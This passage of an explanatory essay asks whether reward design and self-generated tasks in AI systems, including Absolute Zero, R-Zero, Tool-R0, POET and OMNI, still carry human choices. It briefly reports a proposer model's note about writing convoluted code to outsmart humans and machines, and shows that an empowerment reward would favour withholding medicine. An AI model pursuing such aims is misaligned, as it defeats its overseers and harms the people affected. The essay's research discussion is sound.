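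Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, Kahn (2026) describes its method as learning to maximise "a reward that the person training the model establishes". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describe an agent that learns without human data "in a world built to teach it". Silver told WIRED that he would place agents in simulations where they could learn to achieve goals and collaborate, but he was cagey about what the simulations would look like.

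This is a change of emphasis, because the essay had criticised earlier agents for failing to move from simulation to reality. Like AlphaZero, such an agent would learn nothing from human text, but whoever builds the world it learns in decides what that world contains.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in 2026 to build agents that keep learning while they operate. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton wants these agents to handle variation, evaluation and selection on their own. Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* presents their "big world hypothesis" that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. If they are right, a simulated world will always leave things out, and so will an agent's own picture of the real world.

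### Three formulas for intrinsic reward

An intrinsic reward requires no user to name a goal and no institution to measure a result. The simplest version is *prediction error*, which rewards an agent for being surprised. After taking action a in state s, the agent compares its prediction f(s, a) with the next state s′ that it observes:

r = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

*Learning progress*, an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber put forward in 1991, rewards a fall in that error. If e(t) is the average error at time t and k is a number of steps, then

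r = e(t − k) − e(t)

Suppose the barn in the earlier example also contains a faulty television with a single pixel that turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The robot predicts the pixel's next value and whether a well animal will still be well (0) or ill (1) at the next step. If it starts by predicting 0.5 for both, its expected squared error is 0.25 for each. With experience it learns that the animal has only a 1% chance of falling ill, and its expected error for the animal drops to 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. Its expected error for the pixel stays at 0.25.

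Prediction error then gives the robot about 25 times as much reward for watching the television as for watching the animal. Learning progress gives a total reward of about 0.24 for the animal and nothing for the television. But once the robot has learned the odds, learning progress gives it no further reward for checking whether the animal is ill.

*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, rewards an agent for being where its actions make a detectable difference:

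E(s) = max I(A; S′), where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the action A in state s

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that the next state S′ provides about the action. If each action has only one possible result, E(s) is log₂ of the number of different states that the agent can reach.

Suppose the robot stands beside the ill animal. It can step left, step right, give the medicine, or try to pull a lever that isn't there, which changes nothing. These four actions lead to four different states, so the robot's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the animal is well, giving medicine also changes nothing, so there are only three states and empowerment is about 1.58 bits (ignoring the small chance that the animal falls ill). Empowerment therefore rewards the robot for staying beside the ill animal and withholding the medicine. If its builders remove the sensor that detects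 illness, or take medicine off its list of actions, the robot's empowerment is the same whether the animal is ill or well.

### Curiosity in games without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received neither the score nor a signal that a game had ended. The researchers used the score only to evaluate them. In most of the Atari games, the curious agents scored higher than agents that acted at random, and in *Super Mario Bros.* they got through 11 levels.

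This is partly because dying sends a player back to the start, which the agent has already learned to predict, so it meets more surprises by staying alive. Burda and colleagues also suggest that designers set up games to guide players through them, so an agent that looks for novelty tends to make progress. In a bowling game, the curious agent did better than agents trained on the score. The researchers suspected that the flashing scoreboard after a strike attracted the agent. If so, the designers' idea of success influenced it through the images on screen, even though the score was not part of its reward.

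The game already contained human choices, as with the visual cues that make a game easy for people, but the agents did not simply adopt the designers' goals. When two curious agents played *Pong* against each other, they played longer and longer rallies instead of trying to win.

Burda and colleagues also built a case where curiosity fails. They put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent was also rewarded for reaching a goal, but the television greatly slowed its learning of the route. An agent that keeps changing channels is doing what the curiosity formula rewards. People call this a failure because they see nothing worth learning in random pictures. Rewarding learning progress, a measure some task generators also use as a filter, avoids this problem, but wanting to avoid it already involves a human judgement about what is interesting.

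### How rewards themselves get selected

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, give a general account of such judgements. They distinguish the reward that an agent learns from and a measure of *fitness*, F, that scores the agent's whole history h. For an animal, F might be the number of its surviving offspring. The best reward function r\* is the one that produces the fittest learners on average:

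r\* = the r that makes E[F(h)] as large as possible

This method averages over environments drawn from a distribution, so anyone who uses it to design an agent has to choose F and the distribution, just as the designer of J(π) has to choose rewards and tasks.

In one of their simulations, an agent lived in a grid with two boxes, and its fitness was the number of times it ate. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of its life. The researchers searched through many reward functions and found that the best ones also rewarded opening boxes, because agents that had learned to open them early were ready when the food arrived. The search selected rewards for this play-like behaviour because it led to more food.

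A footnote in Silver and Sutton's essay describes a similar arrangement, in which the user's feedback can serve as the overall objective and the agent can construct an intrinsic reward from other signals to satisfy it. Researchers usually select curiosity formulas less formally. They try a formula, look at the scores or the behaviour, and keep it if they like the results.

Selecting a reward in this way does not determine everything it leads to. Human curiosity presumably evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it now leads people to study prime numbers and distant galaxies. Likewise, a form of curiosity that developers selected by testing it on video games might lead an AI system into areas they never considered.

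### Where the human decisions go

| Source of reward | What people no longer decide | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded signals | Whether each action is good, before seeing its results | The goal, the signals to measure, how much later results count, and where the agent may act |
| Prediction error | What counts as success | The sensors, how the system encodes its observations, and the environment |
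| Learning progress | What counts as success | The same, plus the period over which to measure improvement |
| Empowerment | What counts as success | The list of actions, the sensors, the environment, and how many steps ahead to look |

None of these rewards provides the counterexample to premise 1, but they can make the human choices much less specific, which weakens the case for inheritance. A grower who installs a camera to judge when the tomatoes are ripe also lets the program detect things the grower didn't plan for, such as aphids, fungus and a cat among the seedlings. A reward based on the harvest encourages the program to respond to whichever of these reduces the crop, while a reward for learning progress encourages it to watch the aphids only until it can predict them.

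## What is still decided by people when a language model writes its own tasks?

According to premise 4, people's choices still influence an AI system when its tasks are generated automatically. Some language models now write their own exercises, so nobody has to assemble a training set for them. This seems to leave less to human choice than curiosity-driven learning, in which the learner still explores an environment that somebody built. Since 2025, several research groups have built models that write their own exercises and have described them as learning from "zero data". Their papers give enough detail to show much of what people still decided.

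### One model that sets and solves its own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, presented the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which a single language model writes tasks as the *proposer* and tries to complete them as the *solver*. Each task consists of a short Python program, an input, and the output the program produces from that input. The solver is given two of these and has to work out the third.

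Suppose the program multiplies a number of tomato plants by a number of days and by 1.5 litres. It could appear in three types of task:

- In *deduction*, the solver gets the program and the input, say 12 plants and 9 days, and has to predict the output, 162.
- In *abduction*, it gets the program and the output 162, and has to find an input that would produce it. Python runs the program on the solver's answer, so 27 plants and 4 days is as good as 12 plants and 9 days.
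- In *induction*, it gets several inputs with their outputs and a short hint, and has to write the program. The system then tests the solver's program on further inputs that it kept hidden.

For a new deduction or abduction task, the proposer's prompt contains six earlier tasks and a request for a different one. Python runs the proposed program, and the system rejects it if it crashes, uses a module from a forbidden list, or gives different outputs on two runs. For an induction task, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a hint. The system estimates how hard a task is from eight attempts by the solver. The proposer and solver are the same network, and training then updates it on its results in both roles.

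The researchers started this loop with a single example, the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. They say the model could have started without it.

### A reward for tasks that are hard but possible

Let s be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The proposer's reward for a valid task is

r = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

Zhao and colleagues call this a *learnability reward*. Like the filters for RLVR tasks, it rules out any that the solver always or never completes. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, later tried a version that is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. With eight attempts, the two rewards are:

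| Successes out of 8 | Original reward | Reward aimed at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original reward, one success in eight is the best possible result, but aiming for it is risky because the solver may well fail all eight times. If the solver has a probability p of success on each attempt, the proposer can expect a reward of

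(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

This is highest, at about 0.65, when p is about 26%, so the proposer does best with tasks the solver usually fails. The exact target does not seem to matter much, since the version aimed at 50% reduced final accuracy by only 2%.

Neither formula measures how important a task is. Suppose the proposer renamed the variables in the watering program so that it calculated doses of vitamin C for patients with scurvy. The reward would change only if the new names made the program easier or harder to work out. A program that shuffles meaningless letters would earn a higher reward than either version if the solver failed on it more often but still succeeded at least once.

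The formula does not favour useful difficulty over other kinds. Zhao and colleagues compared the proposer's programs with versions that the solver wrote to do the same job. The proposer's versions were slightly more complex on average, and the researchers concluded that it often made code look more convoluted than necessary. In one run with a different base model, the proposer called in its notes for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" that would outsmart both machines and people. The researchers treat this as a safety warning, but it may also partly echo the prompt, which had asked for a difficult puzzle for a "test subject".

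### What the loop achieved

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on a large amount of code. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The final score was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of the same size, which had trained on human-selected problems. The coding average rose by 5.0 points and the mathematics average by 15.2, from 23.9 to 39.1, although the loop included no mathematics problems as such.

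Some of these tests are small. Two of the six mathematics sets come from an American competition with 30 problems a year, so a gain of 13.3 points on one of them means four more correct answers. But the model also improved from 54.0% to 72.6% on a set of 500 problems, which is far too large a gain to be luck.

The starting score was also low. A general-purpose assistant that Qwen's developers made from a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family scored 37.0 in mathematics without self-play. Some of the 15-point gain may therefore have come from learning to reason step by step and finish with a clear answer, which base models do unreliably.

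Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered, using the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model instead of the coding version. The full method raised the model's average score from 39.8 to 46.8. When they trained only the solver role and gave the proposer role no reward, the average still reached 45.4, so about 80% of the improvement did not depend on the learnability reward.

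This is important for premise 4. If a proposer is never rewarded for its tasks, those tasks depend mostly on the underlying model's tendencies and the instructions in its prompt. The network still changed, because the same network was also the solver. But if such a proposer is enough to produce most of the benefit, then most of the benefit came from tasks whose content depended on human text and instructions.

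### What the researchers had fixed

The researchers varied several of the main choices behind the Absolute Zero Reasoner. The rows on task types and earlier tasks come from the ordinary model, and the row on the base model compares the coding version with another company's model.

| Decision | Setting | Result of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gained 3.2 points instead of 10.2 |
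| Types of task | Deduction, abduction and induction | With deduction alone, the average was 3.5 points lower |
| Earlier tasks in the prompt | Six, drawn at random | With none, the average was 3.0 points lower |
| First programs | Written by the base model, starting from the identity function | With programs from the coding-practice site LeetCode, coding ended at about the same level and mathematics was lower |
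| Programming language | Python | Not tested |
| Random behaviour | Forbidden | Not tested |

Even when a model writes its own tasks, the need for easy checking limits which tasks it can set. Zhao and colleagues excluded programs that behave randomly, because Python can't mark a prediction by comparing two values if the program can give a different answer each time. They say they did this to keep the verifier simple, and they hope to include such programs later.

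The result for LeetCode counts somewhat against premise 4. Programs from a human collection gave one model an early lead in coding, but it levelled off at about the same score as the model that started from its own programs. The first set of exercises therefore made little lasting difference to the score, though the subjects of the later tasks might still have differed between the two runs.

People also decided what counted as success. The researchers tried a fourth type of task, in which the solver predicted the error that a faulty program would produce, but dropped it because it needed more computing power without noticeably changing the test results. They also tried extra rewards for complex programs and for varied ones, and found no significant difference. Singh, Lewis and Barto's distinction between a learner's reward and the measure of fitness that selects it applies well here. The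 proposer never received scores from human-written tests, but the researchers used those scores to decide which version of it to keep.

### Instructions in the prompt

The appendix to *Absolute Zero* prints the proposer's full instructions, which are much more specific than one might expect for a model that invents its own tasks. The proposer is told to write a program that "demands deep algorithmic reasoning" and that the result "is meant to be an I.Q. test". The instructions also suggest standard topics from an algorithms textbook, with trees, heaps, stacks, queues and graphs as structures to build, and dynamic programming, recursion and backtracking among the methods to use.

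An IQ test reflects a human idea of what intelligence consists of, as chess did for the early AI researchers. A different prompt could have asked for programs that help a clinic plan its patients' meals, and those programs could be just as deterministic and easy to mark.

Other instructions forbid random numbers, dates and times, reading from files and network requests, and require the program to finish within ten seconds. These rules protect the marking and the computer that runs it. They also cut the tasks off from current events, because a program can use only the facts about the world that the model writes into it. A proposal that breaks the rules on forbidden modules earns −1, less than the proposer gets for a task that is far too easy.

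Zhao and colleagues report that the model proposed string puzzles, dynamic programming problems and practical cases, such as finding the area of a triangle from its sides. Both the prompt and training on public code would be expected to produce the first two kinds, so the experiments can't show which influence was stronger.

The prompts for deduction and abduction seem to have each other's definition of difficulty. In the abduction prompt, where the task is to guess inputs, difficulty means that outputs are hard to predict, while in the deduction prompt it means that inputs are hard to guess. The system still worked, so not every instruction can have been essential.

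### What other "zero data" systems leave to people

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the Python checker. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them, and trained them in turn. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. If a is the share of answers that agree with the key, the Challenger's reward, before a deduction for repetition, is

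r = 1 − 2|a − ½|

The Challenger earns the most reward when about half of the Solver's answers to a question agree. In each round it then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on the ones where between three and seven of its ten answers matched. Three rounds of this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by around seven points, and its scores on general reasoning tests also rose.

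Huang and colleagues restricted the Challenger to mathematics, explaining that its answers are objective, so a majority vote can stand in for an answer key. A vote would be much harder to hold on essays, which rarely match word for word. No person wrote the questions, but people chose the subject because it was easy to mark.

In another test, an untrained Challenger produced about a third of the total improvement in the 4-billion-parameter model and about two thirds in a model twice that size. Training the proposer therefore mattered more in the smaller model than in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, so the 80% figure for that system is not a general rule.

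The clearest case of a human task distribution coming back is Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*. Their system trains a model to use software tools, for example to turn a request for a restaurant table into a correctly formatted command to a booking program. They found that if a generator gets only a general instruction to produce diverse tasks, it falls back on a small set of likely patterns. To prevent this, they give it a specification for every task:

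specification = (domain, type of context, number of tools, number of commands)

The program draws these specifications from what Acikgoz and colleagues call a "user-defined weighted distribution". A user could, for example, give travel a weight of 30% and nutrition zero. These weights work like the shares p₁, p₂, … pₙ in the sum J(π), but apply to subjects instead of individual exercises. People therefore decide how often the generator writes about each subject, even though it writes every task.

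One of the generator's rewards also affects what the solver learns to detect. The generator earns this reward only if the nontrivial values in the correct command also appear in the user's request. If the command books a table for four at 19:00, both numbers must be in the request. This stops the generator from inventing details, but it also discourages tasks in which the right action depends on something the user didn't mention.

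The results of Tool-R0 strongly support machine-written tasks. The system raised the average score by 92.5% relative to the base model and beat models trained on human-curated collections. This suggests that a generator that adjusts to the solver's current ability can set better exercises than those in a fixed list compiled by people. But people still chose the subjects that the exercises cover.

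| System | Subject | How it marks answers | How it keeps tasks varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Short Python programs | By running the code | Earlier tasks in the prompt, with a request for something different |
| R-Zero | Mathematics | By comparison with the Solver's most common answer | A penalty for questions with similar wording |
| Tool-R0 | Use of software tools, in weighted domains | By comparison with the generator's own answer | A new specification for every task |

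Acikgoz and colleagues describe two related systems as narrower than their own. Agent0 uses coding tools to solve mathematics problems, and Dr. Zero learns to answer questions with a search tool. In both, people chose the tool and the kind of question.

Later projects aim at work without a single right answer. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and the solver. If the judge is given a rubric, meaning a written list of criteria, whoever writes it decides what makes an answer good. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges, with and without a rubric, on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 54% of the time without a rubric and 75% with one, and DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 36% to 75%.

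Yu and colleagues also surveyed research on self-play for language models and found that most of it concerns subjects with checkable answers. They connected this to Wei's verifier's law.

### What models propose when nobody suggests a subject

The prompts and specifications make it hard to tell what a model would choose by itself. To study this more directly, Yu and colleagues had several models generate 1,000 queries each without any examples, and compared these with queries from models given human-written examples. The examples came from Self-Instruct, an older project in which researchers wrote 175 varied tasks for language models.

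The researchers used the *Vendi score* to measure how varied each set was. Like Karouzos and colleagues' measure of diversity, it starts from how similar each pair is in meaning. A program puts these similarities in a table, divides them by the number of queries, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, a set of numbers that add up to 1 and show how the variety is spread. The score is

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

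In a simple case, all queries of one kind are identical and different kinds have nothing in common. Each eigenvalue is then the share of queries of one kind. If a model writes about ten subjects equally often, V is 10. If it writes 970 coding queries and ten each about gardening, medicine and law, V is only about 1.2, because the three rare subjects add little to the score. Real queries resemble each other to some degree, so the score is an effective number of kinds and need not be a whole number.

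| Queries | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, no examples | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.5, no examples | 11.1 |
| The 175 human-written examples themselves | 20.0 |
| Queries generated with the whole example set as a guide | 29.1 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower than the first two models. Without examples, a thousand queries from the most varied model were only about as diverse as twelve completely different kinds of query. The models also wrote about different subjects, and their queries fell in markedly different regions when the researchers plotted them by meaning.

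If text were the only influence on these models, their tasks would probably overlap more, because the companies train them on much of the same public writing. Yu and colleagues attribute the differences to what each model absorbed in its initial training. But all four models had also gone through later training on tasks that their developers chose, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two stages. Karouzos and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on code can make answers to open-ended requests more uniform, so the later training is a plausible cause too.

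Human examples made the queries more varied in most cases, and also moved them closer to the examples. Variety depended heavily on how the model was given the examples. When it was asked to extend a few examples or develop a single one, its queries were about as varied as the human set. When it was prompted with the whole set as a guide, variety reached 29.1.

That last figure is some evidence against premise 4 because it exceeds the 20.0 of the human examples. The model did not merely repeat the range of subjects that people had given it. The comparison favors the model, though, because 1,000 queries have more room for variety than 175.

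The Vendi score also can't show whether the variety is worth having. A model that proposes twelve kinds of trivial puzzle can get the same score as one that proposes twelve kinds of neglected disease. The score doesn't identify what is missing either, since a set without medicine can score the same as a set without crosswords. It also misses any difference that the program's representation of meaning ignores. The experiment does show that models given no suggestions have habits, that these habits differ from model to model, and that a small amount of human text can change them.

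### Repetition in different words

Measuring variety is also a practical problem during training, because a proposer can collect rewards by repeatedly writing the same successful question. Huang and colleagues penalise this with BLEU, a score first used to evaluate translations, which counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. Their program groups questions with similar wording and reduces each question's reward by its group's share of the batch. If a quarter of the questions in a batch are near-copies of each other, each of them loses 0.25.

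Removing the penalty lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8. But questions with different wording can require the same calculation. "How many melons are in 12 crates of 8?" and "What is the area of a rectangle 12 metres long and 8 metres wide?" have almost no phrases in common, yet both require 12 × 8. A Challenger could fill a batch with such questions without incurring a penalty.

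Whether the Absolute Zero Reasoner appears to become more or less diverse during training depends on the measure. Zhao and colleagues compared the structure of new programs with that of the earlier programs in the prompt, and tracked how often the same answers came up. Both measures of diversity rose during training. Chae and colleagues, who retrained the system with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, measured *entropy*, which is roughly how uncertain a model is about each next word. Entropy fell during training, although it stayed higher for the proposer than for the solver.

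These findings are compatible. Programs can become longer and more intricate, which makes their structures differ more, while the model becomes more predictable in how it writes them. Neither measure shows whether the tasks cover a wider range of subjects.

### Can the loop move beyond its starting point?

Zhao and colleagues chose code partly because programming languages are Turing-complete, meaning they can in principle express any computation. On this view, using only Python hardly limits the possible tasks. A program could simulate a greenhouse with aphids, a disease outbreak or a game that nobody has played, so a proposer with enough time might reach problems far from those in its prompt.

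But a model that can express a problem may not raise it, just as the seven specialists never considered scurvy. The ban on random behaviour and the ten-second limit also exclude many realistic simulations, though a program can imitate randomness with a fixed list of numbers. The larger difficulty is that the model is rewarded for a simulation of aphids only because it is hard to predict, and other unpredictable programs are easier to write.

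Chae and colleagues make a more formal argument that the loop cannot leave its base model behind. They describe training as a change in the probability of each answer y to a task x:

π′(y | x) = π(y | x) · w(y, x) / Z(x)

Here π is the policy before an update and π′ is the policy after it. The weight w depends on the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the weight. The same applies to the proposer, so if the base model would never write a particular task, the trained proposer won't write it either.

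Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model gives almost any text a tiny probability. Chae and colleagues therefore add a weaker version, in which the algorithm limits how much a very unlikely answer's probability can rise in one training step. But even if each step could raise that probability by at most 1% of its current value, the answer could become about 145 times as likely over 500 steps, the length of Zhao and colleagues' training runs. The formula also treats each task separately, but training on any task changes the same network, so practice on one can make an unlikely answer to another more likely.

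Their experiments also leave the question open. As in Yue and colleagues' study of ordinary RLVR, the base models overtook the trained ones when both had many attempts at a problem, but here the difference was not statistically significant. Self-play seems to preserve more of the base model's range than RLVR on a fixed set of tasks, but there is no clear sign that it extends that range.

The tasks change during training. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction tasks from different points in a run and gave them to both the trained model and its base model. The later tasks were harder and led to longer answers. The tasks moved away from their starting point, but in the direction that the reward favours. These results don't show whether the subjects of the tasks changed.

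Running the loop for more rounds does not always improve the model. In R-Zero, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds before its scores dropped sharply. The news site VentureBeat reports a likely reason. As the questions became harder, the majority answers that the Solver used as its answer keys were wrong more often, so it trained on its own mistakes. Judged against a stronger model, the accuracy of those keys fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Huang told the site that stable long-term improvement remains "a significant hurdle".

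This failure should matter less for the Absolute Zero Reasoner, because Python stays accurate as the programs get harder. The system's gains also grew with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. In R-Zero, larger models also lasted longer before they declined. So defenders of self-play have some reason to expect that bigger models with reliable checkers will improve more than current ones.

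AlphaZero shows how far a learner can move from human habits when its feedback is reliable. The results of its chess games showed whether its unusual moves were good, whereas the learnability reward shows only whether a proposer's task was hard. A proposer that trained for long enough might abandon the textbook exercises in its prompt and write puzzles that people would neither think of nor need. That would weaken the influence of human priorities without bringing the system any closer to the problems people have neglected.

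Zhao and colleagues suggest replacing Python with other sources of feedback, such as the web, simulated worlds or the real one. Tasks from such sources could involve aphids or scurvy, though someone would have to choose the source and decide what counts as a correct answer. To test premise 4 directly, researchers could start the same loop from several base models, with prompts that suggest different subjects, and train each for much longer than 500 steps. If their tasks converged on the same subjects, the starting model and the prompt would matter less than the premise implies. The loops would still share a reward and a checker, so the researchers would need to vary those too.

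## Can a task generator tell interesting tasks from trivial ones without a human standard?

Most systems that write their own exercises filter them by difficulty. The learnability reward, for instance, rules out tasks that the solver always or never completes, but many pointless tasks remain. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical agent that endlessly rearranges silverware in slightly new ways. Six different pieces can be laid in a row in 720 ways, and moving one piece by a centimetre creates another task. Each task may be new to the agent and within its ability, and so pass a difficulty filter.

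The generator therefore has to rank tasks by something besides difficulty. A standard that worked well without depending on people at all would cast doubt on Premise 4. Researchers have tried several standards, which use anywhere from very little human judgement to a great deal.

### The simplest problem not yet solved

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposes to rank tasks by simplicity. His method searches for a new task and a change to the solver at the same time, and accepts the pair if it meets three conditions:

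1. The old solver cannot do the new task.
2. The changed solver can do it.
3. The changed solver can still do every task accepted earlier.

PowerPlay keeps the first pair of task and changed solver that it finds and verifies, then starts again, so the "simplest" task is the one that is quickest to find and check. In one version, it searches through programs that each produce such a pair. A program L bits long can run for a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of the current time limit, which doubles whenever no program succeeds. With a limit of 1,024 steps, a three-bit program gets 128 steps and an eight-bit program gets 4.

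Copying an input to the output counts as a new task only until the solver learns to copy. Schmidhuber considers whether the system could still invent trivial tasks forever by using a new part of the solver for each one. He expects this to end when storage runs out, and usually earlier, because tasks that reuse existing code will often be quicker to find. He concedes that easy tasks may keep the system from hard ones for a while.

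On this account a task is trivial only if the solver can already do it. Memorising an arbitrary string of digits could meet all three conditions, though few people would call it interesting. Schmidhuber suggests that regularly inserting goals from outside could push the system towards what people find understandable or useful. He also notes that PowerPlay's behaviour depends on the search method and on the sets of possible tasks, solvers and search programs. If these are general enough, there are few limits to what the system might eventually do, but the designers' choices still affect what it does first. For example, a task that takes five bits to describe in one programming language may take fifty in another.

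### Terrains that change the ranking

The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET) selects for novelty instead. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses and generates new courses as the walkers improve. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes the original system and a better way to measure novelty.

POET typically starts with a trivial course and an untrained walker. From time to time it makes random changes to courses whose walkers are doing well. It discards the new courses that are too hard or too easy for the existing walkers and adds the most novel of the rest. Each course has its own walker, but POET also tests walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better on it. These transfers were essential for solving the hardest courses.

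The original version compared courses by features that its designers had picked, such as the roughness of the ground and the height of the stumps. It could therefore detect only the kinds of novelty that they had thought to measure. The enhanced version compares how well all the walkers do on each course. It treats very low scores as equal to one another, and very high ones too, then ranks the walkers and rescales the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5. Here is an invented example with five walkers:

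| Walker | Flat ground | Slightly rough ground | Ground with stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| D | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| E, which walks with one leg raised | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Walker E wastes energy on flat ground but steps easily over stumps. The distance between two courses is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their columns. The distance between flat and slightly rough ground is 0, so the rough course adds nothing new. The distance between flat ground and stumps is √(4 × 0.25² + 1²), or about 1.12. A course's novelty is its average distance from the five nearest courses.

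This measure needs no information about stumps or gaps, so it could work in other fields. Suppose the agents were doctors and the courses were patients. The woman with scurvy would count as a novel case because doctors at a rural hospital succeeded where several specialists failed. The measure would have the advantage of picking out an overlooked problem without anyone having labelled it important. But a trivial quiz about the rural hospital's parking rules might also count as novel, because it might reorder the doctors in the same way.

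People also still choose the walkers and decide what earns them points. Wang and colleagues replaced the handful of terrain settings with a neural network that can generate much more varied ground, but the system can still only create terrain for walking.

### Interest written down as rules

Designers can also write their own sense of what is interesting into the program. Douglas Lenat did this in the 1970s with AM, a program for discovering mathematical concepts. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) lists AM among several systems that relied on hand-written rules for judging this, often hundreds of them. These rules gave the systems some early success but made them hard to extend to other fields.

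Besides writing AM's rules, people chose its programming language, Lisp. Lenat and John Seely Brown concluded in 1984 that AM had found interesting mathematics partly because Lisp suited mathematics. For example, a short program can check whether two lists are the same by stepping through both and comparing their items. Deleting only the comparison leaves a program that checks whether the lists are equally long, which is the idea behind counting. A similar deletion in a language designed for something else might usually produce nonsense. PowerPlay has no rules about what is interesting, but the language of its search programs could influence it in the same way.

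### A language model as the judge

Zhang and colleagues think that formulas for measuring how interesting a task is will keep failing. They appeal to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, an agent rewarded for novelty may produce endless solutions that differ only on the surface. Their alternative, OMNI, uses a language model as the judge, because such models have learned from huge amounts of text in which people discuss what they find interesting or boring.

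OMNI first gives each task a weight based on learning progress, which here means how much the agent's success rate has recently changed. A language model then labels the tasks as interesting or boring, given what the agent can already do, and the program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.

The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the building game *Minecraft*. The researchers counted 15 of the game's tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood and making an iron pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks that only changed a number, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 dummy tasks that the agent always failed. If all 105 interesting and boring tasks had the same learning progress, the interesting ones would get 14% of the practice on those tasks without the judge and over 99% with it.

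A second test used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, each an instruction such as "go to a ball, then open a door". A third test, set in a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, used tasks that GPT-4 invented rather than a fixed list. GPT-4 also wrote the code that checked them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned if the success rate was at least 20% in the first two tests or 60% in the kitchen.

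| How training chose tasks | Crafter, interesting or boring | Crafter, interesting only | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress alone | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

These results support premise 4, because a model of human interest made automatic task selection clearly more useful. With OMNI, the agent even learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly practised them, presumably because making an iron pickaxe requires collecting plenty of wood first.

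Learning progress also accounted for much of the gain in Crafter. It raised the number of interesting tasks from 3 to 9, and the judge then raised it to 14. The kitchen result is harder to interpret. The other two methods drew their tasks at random, with up to ten conditions to meet in sequence, and most of these tasks were too difficult. GPT-4 was asked for tasks that were learnable as well as interesting, so part of OMNI's lead there probably came from choosing feasible tasks.

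The largest gap in the evidence is that Zhang and colleagues tested a human standard of interest against no standard, but not against a non-human one such as enhanced POET's ranking measure. That measure might have discarded many of the same tasks, because collecting two pieces of wood would probably rank a group of agents in much the same order as collecting one.

### Where the labels came from

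The language model's instructions for Crafter included three worked examples, written by the researchers, of how to decide which tasks were boring. In one, the player can already collect wood, and the correct answers mark collecting two or three pieces as boring. The researchers had built the experiment's boring tasks on the same principle. OMNI did almost as well as a version they tested that used their own labels to judge tasks. The Crafter experiment therefore shows that a language model can apply a human distinction after a few examples, which is easier than working out for itself what is worth learning.

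In a variation on this experiment, the human standard was wrong for the learner. The researchers added tasks with the same goal in different words, such as "gather wood" alongside "collect wood". The language model rated the rewordings as boring, as most people would. But the agent had no knowledge of English, so it still had to learn "gather" as a new word. With OMNI, the agent learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 it learned with learning progress alone. When the researchers told the language model that the agent did not understand synonyms, the number rose to 393.

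This is a small, clear case of inherited salience. The judge neglected tasks that mattered for the agent because they would not have mattered to a person. The researchers corrected this easily, but only after they had noticed the shortfall and worked out its cause.

### Worlds written in code

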